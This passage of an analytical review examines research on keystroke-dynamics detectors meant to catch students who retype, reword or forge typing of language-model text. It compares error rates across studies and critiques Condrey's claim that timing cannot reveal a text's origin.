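TypeNet, a neural network that processes key events in order, let through none of the forgeries, even without retraining. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to its handling of sequence, plausibly, since their forger generates each timing separately and so doesn't reproduce realistic longer rhythms. But they did not test TypeNet against a forger that imitates sequence, such as Condrey's third forger.

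TypeNet also made many mistakes on ordinary writing, although the paper's labels make it hard to say which kind. The results for forgeries appear as "false reject rates". In one passage, Mehta and colleagues use this term for assisted work that a detector accepts as honest. In another, they use it for honest work that a detector flags. Only the first meaning makes sense for the forgeries, since none of them was honest. (The formula for retraining has a similar problem. It gives the forgeries the label that the paper uses elsewhere for honest writing, presumably by mistake.)

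The paper gives TypeNet's two error rates on ordinary writing as 29.2% and 28.3%. Whichever rate is which, the model wrongly flagged more than a quarter of honest work and missed more than a quarter of assisted work. It accepted most of the honest writing, so it can't have stopped the forgeries simply by rejecting everything. But few universities could use a detector that wrongly flags more than one honest student in four.

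Condrey describes an insecure method and Mehta and colleagues describe a successful repair, but their results agree. In both studies, the classifiers that failed had trained on human typing and on something quite unlike a good forgery. Condrey's had examples of crude software, and Mehta and colleagues' had examples of people copying and paraphrasing. A classifier learns to separate only the kinds of data it trains on, and these classifiers labelled the forgeries as human. Once Mehta and colleagues added forgeries to the training data, their detectors learned to recognize them. The same explanation is consistent with Stefan and colleagues' low pass rate of 1.5%, because their classifier trained on forgeries from the start.

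Mehta and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of this repair. They retrained the detectors on output from one forger and tested them on more output from the same forger. The detectors learned to recognise patterns in this forger's output, but a student could use a different forger. The results for forgeries also leave out how often the retrained detectors flagged honest writing, so the repair may have made such false alarms more common.

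### Forgers that the detector has not met

Lotto and colleagues tested what happens when the forger changes. They studied malicious USB devices that register as keyboards and type harmful commands. A writing platform faces a very similar problem, because its detector must also accept any person, including people it has no record of, and reject any program.

The human typing came from a public collection of 18,816 sessions. *Dataset of Human-written and Synthesized Samples of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (González, 2022) paired real typing samples with forged versions of the same text. Lotto and colleagues used some of these forgeries and added their own, for a total of twelve forgers. Each forged session has the same keys as a human one, so a detector cannot tell them apart by their wording. It receives only how long each key was held and the gaps between releasing one key and pressing the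 next.

The forging programs fall into three groups. The simplest choose timings at random from human ranges or imitate only a little of the structure of human typing. Those in the middle group make each timing depend on the keys before it and use data from the person they imitate. The most complex are neural networks trained to produce timings that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

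Lotto and colleagues' main measure is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human session. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%. Detectors trained and tested on the same forger scored above 90% in every case, using only 70 keystrokes, or about a dozen words. Longer samples usually added little.

The same detectors often did much worse against other forgers, depending on whether those forgers produced timings in a similar way to the one used in training. A detector trained on one purely random forger could recognise others of that type, but it did poorly against two that were only slightly more elaborate. One of these copies pairs of hold times and gaps from real typing, and the other makes each timing depend roughly on the one before. Mehta and colleagues' test could not reveal this weakness.

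More complex forgers were not reliably harder to catch. Detectors trained on some forgers from the middle family scored above 90% against the neural networks, but those trained on the neural networks did poorly against several simpler forgers. Lotto and colleagues suggest that the networks may produce only a narrow range of human-like rhythms, while simpler methods imitate others. A toolmaker who trains a detector only against the most advanced forger could therefore miss simpler ones.

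Training on several forgers at once helped, but unevenly. After training on a single related forger, one detector could separate two of the middle family's forgers from people almost perfectly. It became much worse at recognising those two when a different forger supplied half of the training examples. Training on the best mixture, which covered all three families, gave scores above 90% against nine of the twelve forgers and 89% against a tenth. The score was about 71% against the other two, the slightly elaborate forgers from the simplest family, although one of them had supplied a fifth of the forged training examples.

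A claim that a product detects forged typing means little without a list of the forgers it was tested against. It also matters whether the developer kept some of those forgers out of the training data, because the same detector could score 97% against familiar forgers and 71% against an unfamiliar type.

Lotto and colleagues' scores are also not yet ready for a university or publisher to use. The researchers generated the forged timings as data and never sent them through a real device and operating system, which might add new signs of software or obscure the existing ones. (Hardware that authenticates the keyboard is a separate defence that does not depend on rhythm.) They did not measure how often the test would wrongly flag people in everyday use. Their human data do not cover every kind of keyboard or accessibility tool, and someone who types with a switch or an on-screen keyboard may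 have a rhythm unlike any in the training data.

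## Detecting a person who retypes a model's text

A student who retypes a model's essay can get past checks for both pasted text and unusual typing rhythm. If a tool can't detect retyping, its certificate is evidence only that a person was typing, though most readers would take it to mean that the person composed the text.

The best remaining evidence is the difference between composing and copying. Condrey argues that timing alone cannot show who composed the words. Several research groups have tested keystroke detectors against retyping, contrary to Condrey's statement that no existing detector had been tested this way. Their results range from near-perfect detection to little better than guessing.

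### Signs of copying

Crossley and colleagues logged the keystrokes of 500 people composing essays, then had other people retype the same essays. The table gives some of the averages, counting any gap longer than 200 milliseconds as a pause.

| Measure | Composed essays | Retyped essays |
|---|---|---|
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Number of revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Length of a deletion | 4.4 characters | 1.5 characters |
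| Final text ÷ everything typed | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Length of a pause | 1.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Number of pauses within words | 409 | 765 |

Insertions showed the largest difference. Composers often went back to add something, and copyists almost never did. Copyists also deleted very little at a time, which suggests that they were mostly correcting typos.

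The ratio of final text to everything typed is the reciprocal of Cursive's effort score. The averages in the table correspond to effort scores of roughly 121% for composers and 105% for copyists. But composers' ratios varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A composer one standard deviation above the average would have a ratio of about 0.94, which is ordinary for a copyist. A teacher who relied on the effort score alone would therefore misjudge many honest writers.

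Pauses are harder to interpret. Composers paused longer before words, on average, than people who were retyping (1.4 seconds against 1.0), but their median pause was shorter (0.43 seconds against 0.57). This is because composers paused briefly before most words and for a long time before a few. A check that treats longer pauses as a sign of composing would therefore give the wrong result if it used only the median.

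Copyists paused more often in the middle of words than people composing their own text. Crossley and colleagues think this is because a person can hold only a little of the source in working memory. The copyists may instead have been slower typists, who often leave 200 milliseconds between ordinary keystrokes. The study can't rule this out because different people did the composing and the copying.

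However, studies that gave both tasks to the same people found similar patterns. Conijn and colleagues (2019) compared emails with a copied fable, and a classifier told the two apart with 78% accuracy. In *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019), Trezise, Ryan and colleagues had 62 university students compose a text, retype it, and copy out a text by someone else. When composing, the students typed more slowly and in shorter bursts, paused for longer, and revised more.

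Trezise and colleagues found these differences even when students copied their own words, so an author typing up their own handwritten draft is likely to look like someone retyping a model's text.

### Three errors in 300 essays

Crossley and colleagues collected the composed essays before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay without reference materials. Trained raters scored 4,992 essays, and the researchers chose 500 of the better ones to stand in for a language model's text. The copyists, also from Mechanical Turk, each retyped one of these essays word for word from a copy shown beside the typing box.

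Both groups contained the same essays, so a classifier couldn't separate the groups by topic or quality of writing. The researchers trained classifiers on 65 measures of pauses, bursts, revisions and speed, using 70% of the logs, and tested them on the other 300. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best and was right 99% of the time. Three other methods scored between 96% and 98%, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of classifier.

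The random forest made three errors, but the paper reports them inconsistently. In the table and one passage, it accepted two retyped essays and flagged one composed essay, while a later passage reverses these numbers. The later version is probably right, because the test set should contain 150 essays of each kind, and the table's totals match that only if its row and column labels are swapped. The random forest would then have flagged 2 of 150 composed essays (1.3%) and accepted 1 of 150 retyped essays (0.7%). With so few errors, neither rate is precise. Two false flags in 150 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 5%.

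One of the two flagged composers made no insertions and the other made three, and one of them deleted nothing. Both essays were on topic and free of spelling and grammatical mistakes. Crossley and colleagues suggest that these people may have planned carefully and then typed fluently, or that they may have used AI, since GPT-3 was already available. If they used AI, they were mislabeled as composers and the detector was right to flag them. The copyist who passed as a composer had unusually long pauses and many insertions, perhaps because they weren't paying attention to the task.

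The experiment made copying easier to detect than it would be in a real course. The copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing. The researchers told them to copy exactly and avoid irrelevant activities, then removed logs that showed pasting or irrelevant activities, along with copies that left out too much of the original. These checks could easily have excluded someone who got distracted or rewrote several sentences. The source was also on the same screen, whereas a student copying from a phone has to look away. Crossley and colleagues call the study preliminary and planned to collect essays on other tasks and subjects.

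### Copying in real exams

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that people take at home to prove their English for uses such as university admission. In one task, test takers have 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to type an answer. The exam software blocks pasting, so anyone who wants to use a prepared or generated answer has to type it out. Proctors review a video of each session afterwards to check for cheating.

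In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (2025), Niu, Shih and other Duolingo researchers trained detectors on 12,000 copied answers and 126,000 clean ones from exams taken between January and August 2024. The detectors use the timing of each key press, whether it added text, deleted text or moved the cursor, whether it was a punctuation mark, and where in the answer it happened. The data doesn't include which letters a person typed, so the detectors can't simply look for words that language models use often.

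The researchers measured performance in two ways. The first is the area under the curve, which Lotto and colleagues also used for forgeries. Here it is the chance that the detector rates a copied answer as more suspicious than a clean one. The second is the share of copied answers the detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of clean answers.

| Detector | Information used | Area under the curve | Copied answers caught at 1% false flags |
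|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Summary figures | 84.91% | 11.12% |
| LightGBM | Summary figures | 86.56% | 12.64% |
| Convolutional network | Key events in order | 84.96% | 15.18% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | Key events in order | 94.76% | 39.05% |
| Convolutional network with transformer | Key events in order | 95.22% | 41.41% |

The best detector looks much better on one measure than on the other. Its area of 95.22% means that copied answers usually score as more suspicious than clean ones. But a threshold that flags only 1% of clean answers must be higher than the scores of the other 99%, and more than half of the copied answers scored below it. The test portion contained about 2,400 copied answers and 25,200 clean ones. At this threshold, the detector would catch about 994 copied answers, miss 1,406 (a pass rate of 58.6%), and wrongly flag 252 clean ones.

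The way an answer develops over several minutes seems to reveal copying better than the rhythm of neighbouring keys does. In the table, a convolutional network on its own, which finds patterns in short runs of keys, did little better than the detectors that used averages and counts. Adding an LSTM or a transformer, which can connect events far apart in the answer, more than doubled the share of copying caught.

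### Cheats who had already been caught

Laboratory researchers know who copied because they assign the tasks. Niu and colleagues studied real test takers, so they had to rely on past decisions. They counted an answer as copied only if proctors had confirmed the use of an outside source and both a text detector and video evidence supported that finding. They counted an answer as clean if the test taker had received a certified score and had no previous violations.

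The 58.6% pass rate leaves out cheats who weren't caught. Some test takers may have changed enough words to get past the text detector, or kept their source out of the camera's view. Niu, Yancey and colleagues (2024), who developed a text detector for the exam, note that people introduce typos, drop words and replace others as they copy a model's answer. If the cheats who escaped were better at typing naturally than those who were caught, the true pass rate would be higher.

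The clean answers probably include some from copiers who weren't caught. When the detector flags one of these answers, it counts as a false flag, which makes the detector look worse than it is. If 100 of the 252 clean answers it flagged were really copied, the false-flag rate for honest test takers would be about 0.6%, and Duolingo could lower the threshold to catch more copying without exceeding 1%. The two problems bias the results in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

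Proctors can also wrongly conclude that someone copied. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, secretly attached fake copy-typing flags to the exams of people with certified scores. Proctors upheld about half of these flags in the first of two trials. Their guidelines at the time listed "irregular typing patterns" as one sign of copying in the video. If proctors used the same sign in 2024, the copied answers in Niu and colleagues' data may include too many from people whose typing already looked suspicious. A detector trained and tested on those answers would seem more accurate than it was.

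The video and the text detector make these labels better than a proctor's impression of the typing alone. But Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that Duolingo has no verified answers for genuine flags, so when a proctor rejects a flag, nobody knows whether the person was honest or the proctor missed a cheat.

### Answers copied from ChatGPT

The copyists in Crossley and colleagues' experiment retyped essays written by people. For *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024) collected keystroke data from 40 students who answered questions without help in one session and with ChatGPT and the internet in another. The students gave opinions on current affairs or explained school science, such as how to separate sand from salt.

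Kundu and colleagues' detector was a version of TypeNet, the neural network that later resisted Mehta and colleagues' software forgeries. They report an accuracy of 81% on these students, with a pass rate of 22.6% and a false-flag rate of 28.2%. These figures can't all describe the same test, because an accuracy of 81% means an overall error rate of 19%, and an overall rate can't be lower than both of the rates it combines. With error rates like these, a university couldn't use the detector to accuse anyone.

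Mehta and colleagues got better results from the retyped answers with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They measured success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are copied, and recall, the share of copied answers that the detector flags. LightGBM had an F1 score of 90.9%, compared with 82.2% for TypeNet.

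Some of LightGBM's advantage may have come from the text. Besides timing, it uses measures such as spelling mistakes, average word length and the number of nouns per sentence. ChatGPT rarely misspells words, so the detector could partly be recognising ChatGPT's prose, as an ordinary text detector does. That may be useful in practice, but it would make the result weaker evidence that copying leaves a trace in the typing. The students also always worked without help first and with ChatGPT second, so practice or boredom could account for some of the difference between sessions.

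*LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) describes a more closely supervised experiment with 69 university students in Korea. Each student composed answers of 100 to 120 words, reworded ChatGPT's answers to similar questions, and retyped other ChatGPT answers exactly. A researcher in the room checked that they followed the instructions. The experiment then tested whether detectors could tell composed, reworded and retyped answers apart for students who were not in the training data.

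The detectors recognised between 94% and 100% of the retyped answers, but only between 83% and 95% of the honest ones. They mistook most of the remaining honest answers for reworded ones. A teacher who treats both retyping and rewording as cheating would therefore wrongly flag between 5% and 17% of honest answers.

### Detectors that fail on new data

A university that buys a detector will use it on students and assignments its developers have never seen. Kundu and colleagues tested a similar situation by training TypeNet on some typing datasets and evaluating it on others. Its accuracy fell to between 52% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

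Mehta and colleagues repeated these tests with LightGBM. They used the Stony Brook collection of opinion pieces and restaurant reviews, a University at Buffalo collection in which people typed freely and also copied a speech, and their own collection of answers written with and without ChatGPT. The table shows LightGBM's F1 scores when the training and test data were alike and when they differed in some way.

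| What changed | F1, similar training data | F1, different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Writers (all collections pooled) | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Keyboard (Buffalo) | 97.2–99.1% | 98.0–98.5% |
| Topic (Stony Brook) | 78.9–80.7% | 80.2–82.4% |
| Collection: tested on Stony Brook | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| Collection: tested on Buffalo | 98.9% | 75.7% |
| Collection: tested on the ChatGPT answers | 83.8% | 72.0% |

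New writers, keyboards and topics made almost no difference to the detector. Moving it to a new collection was much riskier, though it worked well on Stony Brook. The choice of source text may explain the Buffalo result. Everyone in that collection who copied a text copied Steve Jobs's commencement speech at Stanford, so a detector that counts nouns and measures word length could have learned to recognise the speech. That would help it only with other copies of that speech.

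The detector's F1 score on the ChatGPT answers fell only from 83.8% to 72.0%, even though it probably flagged nearly every answer, honest or copied, as copied. Its two error rates were 94.9% and 1.0%. Mehta and colleagues label these rates inconsistently, but the F1 score helps to show which is which. If the detector had missed 94.9% of the copied answers, its recall would have been 5.1%, and its F1 score could not have exceeded 10%. So it probably flagged 94.9% of the honest answers and missed only 1.0% of the copied ones. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 67% on a test evenly divided between honest and copied answers.

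(On the same reading, the LightGBM detector trained on retyped ChatGPT answers had a false-flag rate of 4.0% and a pass rate of 12.2%.)

This test mixed retyped answers with paraphrased ones, which are harder to detect, but that doesn't explain why the detector flagged honest work. A more likely reason is that these students, working on their own laptops in a classroom, typed differently from the people in the other two collections, and the detector treated that difference as a sign of copying. A better threshold might have improved its results, but to choose one, a university would need examples of honest and copied work from its own students.

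Detectors can become less accurate when the difficulty of the questions changes. Roh and colleagues trained detectors on questions that mainly asked students to recall, understand or apply something, then tested them on questions that called for analysis, evaluation or new ideas. They also did the reverse. Detectors that used the timing of particular keys and pairs of keys fell below 72% accuracy in both directions. Those that used pauses, bursts of typing and deletions stayed between 81% and 87%, although they were slightly less accurate than the key-timing detectors when the difficulty stayed the same.

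Honest writers change their habits from one assignment to the next, so any fixed idea of normal composing is unreliable. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* (2026) followed middle-school students over several pieces of writing. Most keystroke measures, including many measures of revision, varied widely for the same student. Only a few measures of word-level timing were moderately stable.

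### From 99% to 41%

Part of the gap between Crossley and colleagues' 99% and Duolingo's 41% comes from the choice of measure. Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of copied and honest answers makes a detector look good. If the scores for both kinds of answer followed bell curves of the same width, an area under the curve of 95% would correspond to an accuracy of about 88% at the best threshold. Duolingo's detector would have looked far better if the company had reported that figure instead of 41%.

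But the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap. Crossley and colleagues' random forest caught 149 of 150 copied essays with a false-flag rate of only 1.3%, so it would also do very well on Duolingo's stricter measure. Nor did Duolingo's researchers use a weaker method. Their LightGBM detector is the closest match to the random forest, since it also combines decision trees and works from summary figures. It caught 12.64% of copied answers. (Its figures did not include the amount of inserted text, which was among the most useful measures for the random forest.)

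The exam also gives a detector less text to analyze. The essays in Crossley and colleagues' study averaged 365 words, while test takers have only five minutes for an answer, and Niu and colleagues accepted answers as short as 100 characters. Test takers have little time to go back and insert a sentence, so honest answers may look more like copied ones. Many are also writing in a second language and might hesitate over unfamiliar words even when copying them.

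The studies also differ in how they identified copyists and in the copyists' motives. Crossley and colleagues knew for certain who had copied, whereas Duolingo's figures depend on which cheats its proctors caught. People cheating in an exam know they are on camera, so they have a reason to look natural that paid copyists don't have. No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each affects the results. For a university or publisher, the Duolingo result is still the better guide to what happens outside a laboratory, because its copyists were really trying to cheat.

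### Copyists who pretend to compose

Even the Duolingo result may overstate how well typing analysis catches determined cheats. The test takers had a motive to hide their notes or phones from the camera, but they may not have known that a program was analysing their typing. None of these studies asked people who were copying a text to type as if they were composing it.

Mehta and colleagues accept that a student might slow down or add artificial revisions, but they tested deception only with software forgeries, and no participant tried to fool the system. Bucknell University, where one of the researchers works, nevertheless describes these in an August 2026 summary as tests of whether users could "deliberately fool the system".

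Roh and colleagues left typing speed out of their measures because a copyist can easily change it. They argue that revisions and the irregularity of pauses are harder to disguise. That seems plausible, because a copyist would have to think about where a writer would pause and what changes a writer might make. But the researchers didn't test this, and they supervised their participants closely to make sure that they copied as instructed.

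Pretending to compose might also work quite well. In Crossley and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation for inserted characters was 344, larger than the average of 308, so many honest composers must have inserted very little. A detector that flagged everyone who revised little would flag these people too. A copyist would therefore only have to resemble the most fluent honest writers, and the copyist who passed seems to have resembled them by accident.

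A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Researchers could tell copyists what the detector measures, pay them extra if they pass, and compare their logs with the same people's honest writing. The pass rate would almost certainly be higher than Crossley and colleagues' 0.7%. It might also depend on how long people can keep pretending to compose, which is much easier for five minutes than for a whole term's essays.

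## Paraphrased and mixed writing, and the limit of timing evidence

A student who rewords a model's answer while typing has less need to fake composing, because finding new words is part of composing. That may be why Roh and colleagues' detectors confused honest answers with reworded ones much more often than with retyped ones.

### Ninety students who reworded a model's answers

Mehta and colleagues recruited 90 people, mostly students on a course about language models at IIIT Delhi, an Indian university. Participants answered two questions about how such models work and how useful they are for homework, one in at least 250 words and the other in at least 500. In the first session, they relied on their own knowledge. In the second, they consulted ChatGPT or a similar model and were told to reword its output before typing it. The researchers disabled pasting and made participants turn off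 autocorrect and grammar tools.

| Detector | F1 score | False-flag rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 76.4% | 15.9% | 26.3% |
| CatBoost | 75.7% | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| TypeNet | 86.9% | 17.5% | 17.4% |

(The table reads the paper's inconsistent error labels in the same way as the earlier LightGBM results. For TypeNet the reading makes almost no difference.)

LightGBM did much better on retyped answers, with an F1 score of 90.9%. If a university used the version for reworded answers on 900 honest submissions and 100 reworded ones, it would flag about 143 of the honest submissions and 74 of the reworded ones. Two-thirds of the students it flagged would be innocent.

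TypeNet's lead over LightGBM falls from about ten F1 points to five when the test has equal numbers of honest and reworded answers. The F1 score depends partly on precision, which falls as the share of honest answers rises, so the same detector gets a different score on a different mix. On 1,000 honest and 1,000 reworded answers, LightGBM would flag 159 honest answers and 737 reworded ones, for a precision of 82%, a recall of 74% and an F1 score of 78%. TypeNet would flag 175 and 826, for an F1 score of 83%. To reach 86.9% with those error rates, it would need a test in which about 70% of the cases were assisted.

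TypeNet also had a different task, since Mehta and colleagues trained it to judge whether two typing samples came from the same kind of session. To use it on a single essay, a teacher would need a second typing sample from a session known to be honest or assisted.

As in the retyping experiment, everyone wrote first without help and then with a model. This time they apparently answered the same questions twice, so practice is even more likely to explain some of the difference.

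The keystroke detectors still did better than the software and people that judged the same answers from the text alone. DetectGPT, a text detector from 2023, missed 94% of the reworded passages. Llama 3.3, a language model, got an F1 score of 72.5% at best, on short excerpts. Forty-four people, including faculty members, also tried to identify assisted answers. Their F1 score on complete reworded answers was 48.4%, lower than the 67% they would have got by flagging every answer if half were assisted. Newer text detectors may do better than DetectGPT, but the keystroke data clearly helped here.

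### Accepting a model's suggestions

Many writers type some sentences themselves and accept others from a model. For *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) recorded 63 people writing 830 stories and 615 essays with GPT-3, an early language model. Writers could press Tab to see five ways to continue, then choose one to add to the end of the text. They asked for suggestions about 12 times per session and accepted one 72% of the time. On average, they typed 73% of the final text, and GPT-3 supplied the rest.

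Condrey used these recordings to see whether help from a model makes typing more even. Condrey counted 1,446 sessions, one more than Lee and colleagues report, and grouped them by how often the writer accepted a suggestion.

| Sessions | Number | Average coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Writer accepted fewer than half of the offers | 274 | 1.172 |
| Writer accepted half or more | 1,172 | 1.248 |
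| Stony Brook collection, no model | 13,000 | 0.987 |

Writers who accepted more suggestions typed with a slightly more varied rhythm. The design of the editor probably explains this. An accepted suggestion enters the text in one step, so the rhythm comes only from sentences the person typed. Waiting for five suggestions and reading them also leaves a long gap between key presses, which raises the coefficient of variation.

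The result gives little evidence of how much text the model wrote, because the acceptance rate counts decisions, not words. Someone who asks for help once and accepts it has a rate of 100%. Someone who asks 30 times and accepts 12 suggestions has a rate of 40% and is placed in the low group, despite using far more of GPT-3's text. The task also didn't require anyone to retype a model's sentences. The data show that a rhythm check can miss text inserted between stretches of human typing. A log of insertions would record that text, and CoAuthor's log also marks whether each insertion came from the writer or the system.

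Condrey also describes a mixture that would leave no insertions, in which the writer types out the model's argument by hand but writes their own transitions and topic sentences. Condrey predicts that the log would be indistinguishable from ordinary composition, but doesn't test this. The writer's own sentences would pull the session's averages towards those of honest writing, but a detector that examined each passage separately might still flag the copied ones.

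### The argument that timing can't reveal origin

If timing contained no information about origin, better detectors would not help with any of these cases. Condrey offers a proof of this from three premises:

1. The checker observes only the timing of the key presses, not what the typist is thinking.
2. For a given text and typist, composing and copying produce the same pattern of timing.
3. The copyist types the same characters that a person composing the text would type.

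It follows that a checker who knows the text and how this person types learns nothing from the timing about whether the person composed or copied. As a formula:

I(f(τ); Provenance | s, M_u) = 0

Here τ is the record of times, f is any calculation on it, s is the sequence of characters, and M_u describes how typist u's hands move. Provenance is either "composed" or "copied". The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means the checker already knows what follows it.

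Zero mutual information means that timing doesn't change the odds that a text was composed rather than copied. Suppose a checker thinks composing and copying are equally likely, then finds a three-second pause in the middle of a sentence. If 30% of composed texts and 10% of copied texts contain such a pause, the odds move to three to one in favour of composing. If 30% of both contain one, the odds stay even. Under Premise 2, every possible timing pattern is equally common in composed and copied texts, so none of them is evidence for either. The proof then uses a standard result, the data processing inequality, which holds that no calculation can extract information that the data don't contain, so a cleverer classifier can't do any better.

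The proof is valid, but premise 2 nearly states the conclusion, since timing obviously can't distinguish composing from copying if both produce the same timing. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment, and the retyping studies found that they don't. Trezise and colleagues' results are especially relevant because their students retyped texts they had composed themselves, so the words and the typist were the same in both tasks.

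Premise 3 is also doubtful, because people who are composing type many characters that they later delete. To type the same characters, a copyist would have to invent those false starts and delete them too. The premise is safer if "characters" means only the finished text, but then the composer's extra typing makes equal timing even less likely.

As for premise 1, many detectors observe more than timing. Mehta and colleagues' LightGBM detector counts backspaces, spelling mistakes and nouns. Kundu and colleagues gave TypeNet a code for every key, so it could recognise a deletion. Condrey nevertheless applies the theorem to the systems in both papers. The theorem limits what timing can add once the checker knows which characters a person typed, but not what the checker can learn from those characters, such as how often the writer changed a phrase.

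### How much information leaks

Condrey calls premise 2 "idealized" and accepts that composing and copying differ somewhat in practice. The reply is that the difference is too small for a detector to use. It rests on a formula for the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

lowest error = Φ(−d/2)

In this formula, d is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Suppose the scores of composers and copyists form two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. If both groups are the same size, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. The error rate is the share of each curve that falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

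The formula gives an error of 26.1% for d = 1.28 and 47.2% for d = 0.14, which is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. A threshold that flags only 1% of honest writers would catch about 15% of copyists at d = 1.28 and 1.4% at d = 0.14. If these figures applied to detectors in general, timing would be almost useless as evidence of origin.

The source of the larger value is unclear. Condrey credits d = 1.28 to Kundu and colleagues, describing their work as a study of the coefficient of variation with 1,060 participants. But they studied 40 students of their own and two older collections, used TypeNet, and reported neither the coefficient nor a d of 1.28. Condrey calculated the smaller value from 34 retyping sessions and 37 composing sessions that Kundu and colleagues collected.

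The d of 0.14 is for a single measure, the coefficient of variation, and a detector that combines several measures can do much better. If the measures are independent and each follows bell curves of equal width, their combined d is the square root of the sum of their squared d values. The table shows the results when every measure has a d of 1.28.

| Number of independent measures | Combined d | Lowest error |
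|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 26.1% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 10.0% |
| 9 | 3.84 | 2.7% |

Nine real measures would not help this much, because they overlap. Average pause length and typing speed, for example, partly record the same thing. But a test that combines measures can clearly still have a lower error than a test that uses only one.

On the retyping data that Condrey reuses, Mehta and colleagues' LightGBM detector would be wrong about 8% of the time, given an even mix of honest and copied work. That is far below the supposed minimum of 47.2%. Some of the detector's success may come from recognising ChatGPT's prose, and the test may have included students whose other typing was in the training data. But a real detector can use those clues too, so 47.2% is still not a general limit.

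Even Condrey's own test with the coefficient of variation had an error rate below the minimum. A simple classifier that gave each session the label of its nearest neighbour misclassified 28 of 71 sessions, or 39.4%. Condrey treats this as confirmation of the minimum, but a classifier can get below a true minimum only by luck. Luck is quite possible with so few sessions. If it wasn't luck, the scores don't form two bell curves of equal width, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

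Condrey's practical warning still holds in a weaker form. Condrey pooled 879 retyping sessions from three collections, and all of them passed the rhythm threshold that separates people from crude software. Detectors designed to catch copying do better. Duolingo's best one, which did not rely on timing alone, separated copied answers from clean ones about as well as a single measure with a d of 2.4 would. That d is nearly twice Condrey's larger figure, but the detector still missed more than half of the copying at a 1% false-flag rate. How people type provides usable information, but a university that wants very few false accusations may still miss most copying.

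### Earlier work and a competing product

Earlier researchers had tested detectors on retyping, contrary to Condrey's claim, and the d of 0.14 comes from their recordings of retyped ChatGPT answers. Researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, had also worked on the problem. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reviews their work and reports that keystroke patterns can reliably distinguish copying from drafting.

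Condrey's employer, Writerslogic, has a commercial interest in the argument. The paper concludes that better timing measures won't solve the problem and recommends, among other things, cryptographic records that tie drafts to the final text. The company's *CPoE* describes software of this kind, which creates tamper-evident records of how and when someone wrote a document. Its core code is open, but the Mac and Windows apps are proprietary, and the company has applied for a patent.

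This interest doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but the product has the same weakness as the detectors. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, describes an earlier version and concedes that a person who types a model's output "produces valid evidence". The software is meant to show that someone physically typed the text, not that they thought of it. LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Proof-of-Process*, a proposal to develop the system as an open project, is less careful. It promises to use typing rhythm, pauses and edits to verify that actions "originated from human cognitive processes", a claim about origin that *Witnessd* explicitly says the system can't support.

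### What counts as human-written

Even with a perfect record of where every word and idea in a mixed text came from, someone would still have to decide how much of it must be the writer's own for it to count as "human-written".

Under Condrey's strict definition, the typist must have originated the text, not transcribed, paraphrased or dictated it from another source. By this standard, none of the reworded answers in the 90-student study were the students' own. But if originating a text means composing its words, a thorough paraphrase partly qualifies. The US Copyright Office's test also concerns expression, so someone who heavily rewrites a model's draft may have a claim to the new wording.

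The answers differ because typing, wording and ideas can come from different places:

| How the writer worked | Who typed it? | Who chose the words? | Who supplied the ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyped a model's essay | Writer | Model | Model |
| Reworded a model's essay | Writer | Mostly writer | Model |
| Asked a model for an outline, then wrote the essay | Writer | Writer | Both |
| Accepted some of a model's sentences | Both | Both | Both |
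| Gave a model detailed notes and pasted in its essay | Neither | Model | Mostly writer |

Any minimum percentage of text that the writer must have typed would be arbitrary. Writers typed 73% of the average CoAuthor text, so it would pass a 70% minimum but fail a 75% one. Someone would also have to decide how much editing makes a suggested sentence the writer's own. One CoAuthor participant accepted a suggestion that misspelled "imminent" and corrected the spelling. That surely doesn't make the sentence the participant's own, but replacing every important word might.

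Percentages also leave out ideas. Lee and colleagues point out that writers can take inspiration from a suggestion even when they reject it. To estimate this influence, they looked for suggestions that introduced a new name, such as a person or place. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced one, and writers later reused 20% of those names. The figures for essays were 7% and 14%. In one story, GPT-3 introduced a specialist called Dr. John, and the writer then had the main character take a job filling in for him at his medical centre during a vacation. Counting words would attribute those later sentences entirely to the writer. Counting names also misses many borrowed ideas, since most ideas don't include a name.

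Some certificates treat a language model's text as machine-written even after a person edits it. No Film School's *Verify My Writing/ISA Create a Way to Certify Human Screenwriters* describes a service that checks finished scripts and flags such text. But a plot that came from a chatbot would be hard to detect if the writer composed every line of the script.

Other tools describe the mix of sources in a text and leave the judgment to the reader. iA's *Who Wrote This* presents a text editor that marks what the user wrote, what came from elsewhere and what changed. IETF's *PoP Appraisal* (2026), a draft specification whose source is in Writerslogic's code repository, proposes "tool receipts" to record what a model contributed to a person's text.

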